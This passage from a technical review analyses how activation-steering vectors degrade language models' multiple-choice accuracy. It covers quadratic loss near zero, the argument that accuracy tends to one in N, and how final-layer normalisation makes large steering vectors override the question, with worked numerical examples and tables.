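On a single question, the right answer's probability usually changes in proportion to the coefficient. In the first row of the table, if steering raises only the right answer's logit, by 0.2 per unit, its probability initially rises by 4.2 points per unit. If steering lowers that logit by 0.2 per unit, the probability initially falls at the same rate. The first losses on a test are small because these gains and losses cancel across questions. A vector that lowered the right answer's logit more often than it raised it would cause a linear loss from the start.

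The linear effects of a preference for one letter cancel in the same way. Suppose steering adds t to the logit of B on every question, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and each wrong answer 10%. For small t, helpfulness then rises by about 0.21t on questions where B is right and falls by about 0.07t on the others. If B is right on exactly a quarter of the questions, the linear terms cancel, leaving an average loss of about 0.03t². A model heading toward a constant answer can therefore start with the same kind of parabola as one whose answers are becoming random, so the two can't be distinguished from the beginning of an accuracy curve.

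Steering can also change a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives its top option 70%, is right three-quarters of the time, and gives the right answer 55% on average. If steering raised the top option to 100% on every question, that average would rise to 75%, although the model would answer no more questions correctly. Studies that average probabilities should therefore also report how often the right letter is the most probable one.

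Accuracy based on the model's top choice can stay even flatter at first, because that choice changes only when another letter overtakes the leader. A letter with 70% probability leads one with 10% by 1.95 logits. If the difference between their shifts has a standard deviation of 0.5 per unit of coefficient, the chance that the second letter overtakes the first is about 0.005% at a coefficient of 1, 2.6% at 2 and 17% at 4. This increase is much steeper than quadratic. Such a threshold may partly explain why Phi-3 Mini's MMLU accuracy fell so steeply between the two clamp values that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

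### The same curve in prediction error

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a quadratic law differently. They study cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Their theorem applies to a simplified model without layers or normalisation, in which each context has its own vector and a matrix turns that vector into logits. They also assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the trained model reproduces the exact probabilities in its data.

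Steering acts on this model in a simple way. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after texts that show the target concept, minus its average log probability after the contrasting texts. A coefficient of r multiplies the probability of z by e^(rM(z)), and the model then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The theorem states that near zero

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · r²,

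where V is the variance of M(z) over the tokens that could come next, averaged over contexts.

The linear term is zero because we assume the model is perfectly trained. The slope of the cross-entropy is the average of M under the steered model minus its average in the data. These averages are equal at a coefficient of zero, because a perfectly trained model matches the data. As the coefficient grows, steering shifts probability toward tokens with high M, so the steered average rises above the data average at a rate equal to the variance of M.

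For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely, with M = 1 for one and M = −1 for the other. V is then 1, and the formula predicts an increase of 0.02 at a coefficient of 0.2, which is almost exactly right. At a coefficient of 2, it predicts 2.0, but the true increase is 1.3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues stress that the quadratic law is only local. In their experiments on real language models, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero, even though no real model has learned its data perfectly. A model that uses slightly too few cheerful words, for instance, could predict text better after a little steering toward joy.

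This supports the general picture, but it doesn't carry over directly to multiple-choice accuracy. In the same simplified model, the probability of an individual token changes linearly with the coefficient, at a rate of p(z) times the difference between M(z) and its average. Cross-entropy is flat where the coefficient is zero because it starts at its best possible value, but accuracy isn't guaranteed to start at its best.

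The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering moves a model's probabilities from their original values. It is zero without steering and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero and its first nonzero term is quadratic in the steering coefficient. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that this term is half the variance of the logit shifts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for shifts that are proportional to the coefficient.

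Accuracy can fall linearly with the steering coefficient r even when the KL divergence grows quadratically. By Pinsker's inequality, an answer's probability can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the logit shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 per unit of r, the divergence is about 0.02r², and a probability can change by up to about 10 percentage points per unit. This linear bound limits how fast accuracy can fall at small coefficients, which the helpfulness theorem does not. *CANS* (2026), which steers by rescaling individual neurons, accordingly treats a small divergence on general prompts as a proxy for preserved ability, not a guarantee of it.

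The size of the quadratic term depends heavily on the steering direction. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated it for every direction at several layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. From the largest down, its size per unit of squared length fell by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred of the model's 768 independent directions. One vector can therefore do a million times as much damage as another of the same length, even though both follow a quadratic law.

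### Is there an efficient range?

Wolf and colleagues infer from their two theorems that steering is efficient at small norms, because a linear gain initially exceeds a quadratic loss. If the gain at norm r is gr and the loss is kr², the gain is larger whenever r is below g/k. This holds for any positive g and k, whether g/k is 10 or 0.001, so the shapes of the curves alone don't show that this range contains a useful norm.

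The two quantities also have different units. One might be a change in how often the model refuses harmful requests, and the other is a change in how often it answers exam questions correctly. Comparing them requires a weight w, the value of a point of accuracy relative to a point of behaviour. The net benefit is then gr − wkr², which is largest at r = g/(2wk) and falls to zero at r = g/(wk).

Suppose the probability of an aligned answer initially rises by 37.5 points per unit of coefficient, which corresponds to a B₀ of −0.5 and a tanh curve that rises by 1 per unit, and accuracy falls by 1.6r² points, as in the strongest-noise example above. If a point of accuracy matters as much as a point of alignment, the formula gives a break-even coefficient above 23, far outside the range where either approximation holds. The break-even coefficient drops to about 2.3 if accuracy matters ten times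 as much, and to about 0.23 if it matters a hundred times as much.

The gain may also start slowly. The slope of the tanh curve at zero is proportional to 1 − B₀², so it is tiny for a model that almost always behaves one way. If B₀ is −0.99, a coefficient of 0.5 raises the probability of an aligned answer by less than 1 point, while a coefficient of 2.5 raises it by about 42 points. Steering such a model would be most useful at moderate coefficients, where the curve is steep. The concept probability in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues follows a similar S-shaped curve, which also starts slowly for rare concepts.

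The constants for the gain are less certain than those for the loss. Wolf and colleagues estimate Δλ at 0.1 to 0.4 from the logits, but fitting the theorem's curve to measured behaviour gives 0.5 to 3. They attribute the difference to estimating Δ over the whole range of coefficients, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range where the margin is larger. Restoring the factor of two missing from the theorem widens the discrepancy, because the fitted values then correspond to a Δλ of 1 to 6. The logit estimate is also too high, because it uses the distance between the average aligned and misaligned answers, whereas the theorem needs the smallest gap between any aligned answer and any misaligned one.

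Whether a useful range exists therefore has to be tested. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the coefficient at which output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a fixed loss of quality. *How Far Can You Steer?* applies a similar limit on quality loss to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. It steers each model to increase and to decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, which makes 56 cases.

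For each case, the paper picks the coefficient between −2 and 2, including zero, that changes the behaviour most without exceeding the allowed loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. It then keeps that coefficient fixed and measures both the behaviour and the loss on new questions.

| Allowed loss | Cases that selected any steering | Of those, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
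| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 points on new questions. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their behavioural gain, so nearly all the failures were on the accuracy tests.

That doesn't mean steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point, because the paper requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget and uses only about 1,500 questions per test. If steering corrected 3% of the answers and made another 3% wrong, the true loss would be zero, but the standard error would be about 0.6 points, enough to put the lower end more than a point below zero. The paper acknowledges that its strictest budget is sensitive to this uncertainty. The results with the 3-point budget are better evidence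 that an efficient range exists for most of these cases.

The range also depends on which abilities the budget covers. With the coefficients chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering in these experiments starts where the answer starts, and as described earlier, MMLU scores are poor predictors of performance on longer answers in that set-up.

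## The argument that accuracy tends to one in N

The theorems in the previous section cover coefficients near zero. For very large coefficients, Wolf and colleagues add a corollary that, on questions with N possible answers, the average probability of the right answer is at most 1/N in the limit. This could explain why accuracy would settle at 25% on MMLU. The argument works if its premises hold, but the model it describes ends up putting nearly all its probability on one answer to each question instead of spreading it evenly.

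### The three cases

The corollary uses the same assumptions as the helpfulness theorem. Steering shifts each option's logit by the coefficient times a random number, drawn from the same distribution for every option. The distribution is continuous, so two options never get exactly the same number. The right answer is therefore as likely as any other option to get the largest or the smallest shift.

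The proof considers three cases for a single question:

- **The right answer gets the largest shift.** Its lead over every wrong answer grows with the coefficient, so its probability tends to 1. This happens with probability 1/N.
- **The right answer gets the smallest shift.** Every wrong answer gains on it, and its probability tends to 0. This also happens with probability 1/N.
- **The right answer gets neither.** At least one wrong answer gains on it, so its probability again tends to 0. The proof shows this with the bound from the helpfulness theorem, though the true probability eventually falls much faster than that bound, exponentially in r.

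With four options, the average is at most ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0, or 25%. The unsteered probabilities don't affect the limit, because the original logits are fixed while the shifts keep growing. A model that starts at 90% therefore has the same limit as one that starts at 40%.

If the four letters are the only possible answers, the option with the largest shift eventually gets all the probability as the steering vector grows. Each option is equally likely to have the largest shift, so average accuracy tends to exactly 25%.

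### Certain on every question

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 70% on a question and B, C and D 10% each. Each unit of the steering coefficient adds 0.3 to A's logit and 0.5 to C's, subtracts 0.1 from B's, and leaves D's unchanged. The spread of these shifts is within the range that Wolf and colleagues measured for Llama 2 13B.

| Coefficient | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
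| 0 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.36 bits |
| 1 | 72.7% | 7.0% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 1.26 bits |
| 10 | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.1% | 0.3% | 1.04 bits |
| 20 | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.51 bits |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 bits |

C overtakes A just before the coefficient reaches 10. At a coefficient of 100, the chance that the model answers anything but C is about one in 70 million, so the probability of the right answer is almost 1 if C is right and almost 0 if it isn't. Accuracy is about 25% only when averaged over many questions, because the right answer happens to get the largest shift on about a quarter of them.

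Wolf and colleagues explain the corollary by saying that the model becomes "uniformly random" for large coefficients. This is true of which letter has the highest logit from one question to the next. But the model's answer to any one question is not uniformly random, because the logits of the four letters move further apart as the coefficient grows.

Wolf and colleagues make a better comparison in another appendix, where they discuss the behaviour experiments and equate an infinite steering norm with sampling at a temperature of zero. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature pushes the probabilities toward uniform, while at zero the model always picks its top option. In the example, dividing an option's steered logit by the coefficient r gives its shift per unit of r plus 1/r of its original logit. A coefficient of 100 therefore acts like a temperature of 0.01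 applied to logits that each equal the option's shift per unit plus a hundredth of its original logit.

### How large the coefficient has to be

The corollary gives only the limit, and accuracy may approach it slowly. For example, a model might give its top option a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each, and its top option might be right on 75% of the questions. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, with the strongest noise that Wolf and colleagues measured, the right letter is the most probable on about 36% of questions at a coefficient of 10, 28% at 30 and 26% at 100. With the weakest noise they measured, which is a fifth as strong, accuracy falls to the same values at coefficients of 50, 150 and 500.

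A less confident model would reach chance at a smaller coefficient, half as large if its top option had half the lead. But if accuracy on a fairly confident model flattens out at 25% at a coefficient near 10, independent shifts of the measured size can't fully explain the drop. The noise would have to grow faster than it does at small coefficients, or steering would also have to remove the model's original preference for the right answer.

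### The same vector on every question

The corollary treats the shifts as if they were drawn anew for each question, although the experimenter injects the same steering vector every time. A letter's shift is the inner product of the change in the final-layer vector and that letter's row of the unembedding matrix. The four rows are the same for every question, so the shifts can vary only if the change in the final-layer vector varies. Part of that change is the injected vector itself, and the rest comes from how later layers respond, which can depend on the question.

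The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no later layers, so steering produces the same shifts for every question. They prove that as the coefficient grows, all the probability goes to the tokens that steering favours most, whatever the context. If several tokens tie, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities without steering. On a multiple-choice test scored only on the letters, such a model would eventually give the same letter for every question, unless some letters tied.

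Real models are probably somewhere in between. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effect of steering varies a lot between samples and is often the opposite of the intended one. This suggests that the effect depends on the question at ordinary strengths, although they measured the steered behaviour, not answers to unrelated exam questions. Some of the variation may also come from the letter preferences that steering vectors can carry. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, simple changes to how the data were prepared didn't fix this problem.

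The four letters may therefore not be exchangeable: steering may favour some of them over others across the whole test. Whether this changes the score depends on the answer key. Let wᵢ be the share of questions on which the model ends up choosing letter i, and kᵢ the share on which letter i is right. If the choice is otherwise unrelated to the right answer, the expected score is

w_A k_A + w_B k_B + w_C k_C + w_D k_D.

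This average equals 25% if either the model's choices or the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters. With N options, it can differ from 1/N only if both are uneven.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted the right answers in MMLU, leaving out about 3% of the questions because their options refer to each other.

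| Part of MMLU | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 21.4% | 23.8% | 25.9% | 28.9% |
| Social science | 21.7% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Humanities | 24.2% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| Other | 23.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% |

On this set as a whole, a model whose answers are unrelated to the correct ones has an expected score between 22.9% and 26.9%. If it chose A on 10% of the questions, B on 20%, C on 30% and D on 40%, its expected score would be 25.6%. A score near 25% on MMLU is therefore almost no evidence that a steered model chooses the four letters equally often. Scores on separate parts of the test can be more informative, since always answering D would score 31.1% on social science but 24.2% on the humanities.

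### Letter preferences that were there before

Unsteered models can strongly prefer some answer letters over others. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly across the four letters, Zheng and colleagues found that the original 30-billion-parameter LLaMA chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

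Such a preference doesn't by itself invalidate the corollary, because it adds a fixed amount to a letter's logit, which matters less as the random shifts grow. The limit changes only if steering itself keeps adding more to one letter's logit than to the others.

These models are biased mainly toward particular letters, and less toward particular option positions. Zheng and colleagues measured the bias in GPT-3.5 by computing accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four results. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label any position, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option.

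Their correction method can be used to measure what steering adds. It rotates the options on a small sample of questions and averages each letter's log probability over the rotations. This roughly cancels the effect of the options' content, leaving the model's preference for the letter. Repeating this at each steering coefficient would show how much of the shift is common to all questions, without requiring the answer key.

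### When the vector bears on the question

Accuracy is less certain to approach 1/N if steering favours right answers over wrong ones, or the reverse. A truthfulness vector might do this, since the right option on an exam question is usually a true statement and the others are false.

Suppose the shifts have the same spread as before, but the right answer's shift is larger on average by half a standard deviation. The right answer then gets the largest shift on about 39% of four-option questions, so accuracy tends to 39% instead of 25%. With a negative coefficient, the model picks the option with the smallest shift, which is the right answer on only about 14% of questions. A balanced key doesn't prevent this, because the right answer has the same advantage whichever letter it is assigned. If accuracy settles well above chance at one end of a sweep and well below it at the other, the vector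 is probably related to the subject of the test.

There is little direct evidence on this. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points, while the same method largely preserved the model's abilities when it steered toward compassion. Honesty vectors may interfere more with factual questions, or the method may only have steered harmless text too strongly, as described earlier. With another of their methods, the score stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score over the full range of coefficients, so steering that involves honesty doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

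The vectors used by Wolf and colleagues might also be related to some of the test questions. International law covers discrimination and human rights, for instance, so a racism vector could systematically affect answers on that subject. High school computer science should be a cleaner test of the premise.

### Scores above and below the limit

The corollary gives only an upper bound, so it allows scores below chance. Its proof counts the T most likely tokens, which are the N options only when the score is computed over the answer letters alone. If the ten most likely tokens all got interchangeable shifts that grew without limit, the same proof would cap the right letter's average probability, computed over the whole vocabulary, at 10%.

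Tokens outside the top ten could lower accuracy further, as in the earlier example of a model steered toward evil that answers every question with "destruction".

Accuracy could also stay above 1/N if the shifts levelled off. Wolf and colleagues remark that the change in the final layer doesn't have to be proportional to the coefficient, as long as it never shrinks as the coefficient rises. That isn't enough for the corollary, because such a change can still level off. In the earlier calculation with the strongest noise, accuracy would stop falling at 36% if the shifts stayed at the size they reach at a coefficient of 10 and the original logits stayed intact. Normalisation keeps the logits bounded in real transformers, but it also shrinks the question's contribution to them, so accuracy can fall below 36%.

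### How to test the account

If growing random shifts bring accuracy down to 25%, the model should have low entropy on each question and choose each letter about equally often across the test. With independent, normally distributed shifts, the model in the earlier calculation would have an average entropy of only about 0.2 bits by the time its accuracy had fallen to 28%. If entropies were instead near the 2 bits of uniform guessing once accuracy levels off, that would refute the explanation, even if accuracy were exactly 25%. Low entropy with one letter chosen far more often than the others would mean that most questions share the same shifts.

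The entropy has to be measured on the flat part of the accuracy curve. Before the curve flattens, many questions pass through a near tie between two letters, which gives an entropy of about 1 bit, as in the example at a coefficient of 10.

Researchers who can see only the chosen letters could test for uniform guessing by comparing the model's answers at the two ends of the sweep. Reversing the sign of a large coefficient turns the largest shift into the smallest, so the model should never choose the same letter at both ends. In the four-shift example, it answers C at 100 and B at −100. A uniform guesser would choose the same letter at both ends on about a quarter of the questions.

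## How normalisation makes the model lose the question

The corollary in the previous section assumes that the logit shifts keep growing with the steering coefficient. They can't keep growing in a real transformer, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before it computes the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits settle at values that depend only on the steering vector. The model then gives the four answer letters the same probabilities on every question.

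### Why the vector takes over

Suppose an experimenter adds c·v to the residual stream h at some layer. Later layers only add to the stream, so the final stream is

h + c·v + R(c),

where R(c) is the sum of everything the later layers add. These layers read the steered stream, so what they add depends on c. But they read it through normalisation, which gives them a vector of standard size however large c is. Attention takes weighted averages of such vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices, and a feed-forward network with fixed weights can't turn inputs of limited size into outputs of unlimited size. R(c) therefore stays below some fixed limit while c·v keeps growing.

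The model then normalises this sum once more. When c is very large, h and R(c) are tiny compared with c·v, so the result is close to the normalised steering vector. Whatever the prompt, the logits tend to W·Norm(v), where W is the unembedding matrix, or to W·Norm(−v) if c is large and negative.

The table shows a two-dimensional example with RMSNorm and no later layers. The final stream is (6, 8) on question 1 and (6, −8) on question 2. The steering vector is (4, −3). A's lead over B is twice the stream's second coordinate after normalisation.

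| Coefficient | Question 1, normalised | Question 2, normalised | A's lead on question 1 | A's lead on question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, −1.13) | 2.26 | −2.26 |
| 2 | (1.40, 0.20) | (1.00, −1.00) | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 10 | (1.28, −0.61) | (1.09, −0.90) | −1.22 | −1.80 |
| 200 | (1.14, −0.84) | (1.13, −0.85) | −1.67 | −1.70 |
| Limit | (1.13, −0.85) | (1.13, −0.85) | −1.70 | −1.70 |

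Without steering, the model answers A to question 1 and B to question 2. At a coefficient of 200, it answers B to both, and B's lead differs by only 0.03 between the two questions. Without normalisation, B would lead by 1,184 on question 1 at that coefficient, and its lead would keep growing as the coefficient increased.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives direct evidence that normalisation can limit the effect of a steering vector of ordinary size. It trained vectors, one layer at a time, to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that those at layers 23 and 24 helped less than those at nearby layers. Inserting a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 largely restored the performance, so the normalisation was limiting the effect of the earlier vectors.

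### Which positions have to be steered

The proposition requires a nonzero vector at every token position because it describes the logits at every position. A one-letter answer depends only on the logits at the last position, and the proof still holds for those logits when only that position is steered. Attention then brings in information from the unsteered earlier positions, but the later layers' additions at the last position are still bounded.

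The limit is therefore the same, but the model probably needs a larger coefficient to approach it. If every position gets the vector, the normalised inputs to the later layers become nearly identical across positions. Attention then averages near-copies of one vector, so R(c) also stops depending on the question. If only the last position gets the vector, attention can still draw information about the question from the earlier positions, and R(c) keeps adding some of it to the stream. This fits Bhandari and Wade's result that MMLU accuracy stayed flat when they steered the last position and fell to 36% when they steered every position.

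Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tried steering only the last position, at every layer of Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 8B with a vector for joy, and at a middle layer in other runs. They found that a few tokens came to dominate at large coefficients, as with whole-prompt steering, but they don't report MMLU accuracy for this set-up.

### The four letters at the limit

Suppose that as the steering vector grows, the logits of A, B, C and D approach 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 on every question. After rescaling to sum to 1 over the four letters, the limiting probabilities are about 0.29, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.26. Their entropy is 1.99 bits, almost the 2 bits of uniform guessing.

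However, A always has the highest probability. If the researchers score the model's top choice, its accuracy equals the share of questions whose right answer is A, which is 22.9% in the version of MMLU that Zheng and colleagues counted. If they average the probability of the right letter instead, the model scores 24.9%. The same logits therefore look like a constant answer under the first scoring rule and like uniform guessing under the second.

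At the negative end of the sweep, RMSNorm reverses the sign of every logit. C then becomes the top choice on every question, and top-choice accuracy is 25.5%.

The proposition allows the four logits to be far apart. If A's logit were 3.2 instead of 1.2, A would get 75% of the probability on every question. There is no obvious reason for a vector that represents evil or joy to favour one letter strongly, but a vector built from lettered options might.

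The longer the added vector is relative to the rest of the final stream, the less the question affects the logits. If ρ is the ratio of their lengths and the two are at right angles, normalisation multiplies the question's contribution to the logits by 1/√(1 + ρ²). The table applies this formula to a model whose logit for the right letter is normally 3 higher than for each wrong letter, using a steering vector that favours no letter.

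| ρ | Right letter's lead | Right letter's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.12 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 31% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 27% |

In this calculation, the right letter's probability falls to nearly 25% without any random shifts. Top-choice accuracy stays at 100% because the right letter always keeps a small lead.

Adding the slight letter preferences from the first example changes that. Once ρ passes 10, the model starts answering A on questions whose right answer is C. The same happens on questions whose answer is B once ρ passes 15, and on those whose answer is D once ρ passes 30. At ρ = 12, the model still answers about three-quarters of the questions correctly, although the right letter's average probability is only about 30%. Real models should lose the question at lower values of ρ, because the calculation assumes that the later layers work normally,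 even though their input is mostly the steering vector.

The stream gets longer with depth, so a vector that is as long as the stream where it is added is shorter than the stream at the output. *Angular Steering* found that the stream's length in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct roughly equals the layer number, so a vector as long as the stream at layer 16 is about half as long as the final stream. A vector can therefore be large enough to disrupt the layers that process the question but still too small to dominate the output directly.

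### Turning the stream or lengthening it

Adding a vector changes both the direction and length of the stream, but normalisation keeps only the direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with one to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from activations. The classifiers did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, but were near chance when given only the lengths.

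Aparin and Gaintseva also steered at three-quarters of each model's depth and then shrank every activation back to its original length. This made little difference compared with leaving the extra length in place. We would expect this if ordinary steering does its damage by turning activations away from the directions that carry the question.

Length did matter in another of their experiments, which set each activation at a fixed angle to the steering vector. At the strongest setting, making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, while the steered behaviour changed by only about 2.5 points. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. Another possible reason, based on the formula for the final stream, is that later layers add vectors of limited size, which turn a long stream less than a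 short one. Any errors in those vectors would therefore do less damage.

### Which words replace the letters

So far the probabilities have covered only A to D. Over the whole vocabulary, the four letters may have almost no probability, as in the earlier example of a model that always answers "destruction". If "happiness" has a logit of 12 and A has a logit of 1.2, "happiness" is about 49,000 times as probable as A.

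Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked at the ten most probable next tokens for each of 12 concepts at a coefficient of 200. These included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for the joy vector, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for the maths vector, and "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for the medical vector. Their lists leave out word fragments and are not exhaustive.

The most probable tokens aren't always related to the concept. For some layers and concepts, punctuation such as a dash or full stop became the most likely token over part of the range. Tokens related to the concept were also less often among the most probable when the vector was added at an early layer. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) studies vectors trained to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, and interprets them by computing W·Norm(v), the same expression as in the limit. It finds no concentrated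 preference for particular words in vectors from the middle layers, but an increasingly concentrated one near the output. How completely the answer letters lose their probability may therefore depend on the type of vector and the layer.

### Why most words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, before the limit, most tokens whose probability changes under steering don't move in only one direction as the coefficient grows. Their proof uses the simplified model described earlier, where steering with coefficient c multiplies each token's probability by e^(cM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M measures how much more common the token is after texts that show the concept than after the contrasting texts.

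As steering gets stronger, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M across tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. This average keeps rising because steering moves probability toward tokens with high M. A token therefore gains probability until the average passes its M and then loses it, except that the tokens with the highest M always gain and those with the lowest M always lose.

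For example, suppose "table" has M = 0, "cruel" has M = 2 and "murderous" has M = 3.

| Coefficient | "table" | "cruel" | "murderous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 20.4% | 13.9% |
| 1.75 | 22.7% | 31.7% | 45.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% |

"Cruel" peaks at a coefficient of about 1.75, where the average of M reaches 2. Tokens that belong to the concept always peak later than the others, so a range of coefficients can make the concept prominent while the model still uses varied words. The peak's position also depends on the prompt, which is a reason to adapt the coefficient to each prompt.

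The theorem also requires each context to contain tokens from only one concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match fixed sets of words.

The simplified model's lack of normalisation matters more for multiple choice. In this model, a token that belongs to neither the target concept nor the contrasting texts has M = 0. If all four answer letters have M = 0, steering multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions never change. An "evil" vector could then drive the letters' total probability almost to zero without lowering accuracy, if accuracy is measured after rescaling the probabilities of A to D to sum to 1. The theorem can therefore explain why concept words displace the letters, but if the model also stops favouring the right letter over the others, that must have another cause, such as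 normalisation.

In real language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probability of most tokens they plotted rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, while that of a few kept rising. They plotted only the eight tokens that were most probable at the largest coefficient, so the plots show little about the rest of the vocabulary.

### The evidence from prediction error

The experiments cover eleven models: a one-layer GPT with nine million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The cross-entropy curves described earlier levelled off at large positive and large negative coefficients, whether the vector was added at an early, middle or late layer.

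The levelling-off is good evidence that the logits stop growing. Without normalisation, cross-entropy would keep rising in proportion to the coefficient, because the logits of the tokens that steering disfavours would keep falling relative to the others. In the earlier example with two equally likely tokens and M = 1 and −1, cross-entropy rises by 1.3 at a coefficient of 2 and would rise by about 199 at 200.

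The levelling off of cross-entropy is weaker evidence that the output no longer depends on the prompt. Cross-entropy would also level off if the logits stopped growing but still differed from one prompt to the next. The proof rules this out in the limit, but it doesn't give the coefficient at which a particular model gets close to that limit. The MMLU curve can't settle this either, because of the scoring problem described earlier.

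### Do the two accounts cover different ranges?

The random-shift account and the normalisation account both allow a score near 25%, but they disagree about the model's answers.

| | Growing random shifts | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shifts at large coefficients | Keep growing | Level off |
| Letter probabilities | Differ between questions | The same on every question |
| Entropy on each question | Close to 0 bits | Any fixed value, close to 2 bits if the letters' logits are similar |
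| Top choice | Varies with the question | One letter throughout |

These claims need not conflict at small coefficients, where Wolf and colleagues found that the logits move roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Small steering vectors can also affect questions differently, because the later layers respond differently to each question and the final normalisation divides by a length that depends on the question. The conflict arises when the corollary extends the proportional relationship between logits and coefficient to infinitely large coefficients.

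Geometry gives a rough estimate of where the random-shift description stops working. If the added vector is at right angles to the rest of the final stream, the normalised stream moves by 0.29 of its own length at ρ = 0.3, which is close to proportional. It moves by 0.77 lengths at ρ = 1 and by only 1.17 at ρ = 3, and it can never move by more than 1.41. Random shifts are therefore a reasonable description up to a ratio somewhat below 1, and the fixed limit becomes a good one only at ratios of 10 or more. In between, the shifts level off but the question still affects the answer.

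Many published experiments stay at the lower end of the range. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests added vectors only up to the length of the activation, and Aparin and Gaintseva's strongest setting is roughly equivalent. Li and colleagues use coefficients of −1.5 and 1.5. If their vectors are as long relative to the stream as those in *FearCaut-Qwen*, they add about 0.2 times the stream's length, which would help explain why most of their MMLU scores barely changed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* notes that researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units, which makes other sweeps harder to place. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use coefficients of 200, which are probably well into the upper range.

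Wolf and colleagues' experiments probably extend into the middle range. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B, adding their racism vectors at 20 layers. If these vectors all point the same way and the final stream has a length of about 32, ρ is about 1.6 when the coefficient is 2.5 and about 6 when it is 10. They say accuracy converges to one quarter for Llama 2 13B, but they don't report the length of that model's stream, so its ratios could be quite different.

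Still, normalisation is a more plausible explanation than random shifts for a curve that flattens at 25% near a coefficient of 10. In the earlier calculation, random shifts alone left accuracy at about 36% at that coefficient.

Researchers could check this by measuring how much the probability of A varies between questions. Its standard deviation should be near zero if normalisation has removed the question's effect, and about 0.43 if the model confidently chooses each letter on a random quarter of the questions. They can also predict the final probability of each letter before running the sweep, by multiplying the normalised steering vector by the unembedding matrix. When they steer several layers, the same proof applies to the sum of the vectors, provided the sum isn't zero.

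## Whether the loss can be avoided

Most remedies for the loss of accuracy assume a different explanation from the normalisation account. Ordinary inputs produce activations in only part of the activation space. According to this explanation, a large steering vector moves activations out of that region, and the later layers process them badly because they were not trained on anything similar. If so, a method that steered while keeping activations inside the region would avoid the loss.

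### Preference, utility and validity

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this explanation into formulas. They take a prompt with two matched answers, one that shows the steered behaviour and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

- preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)
- utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

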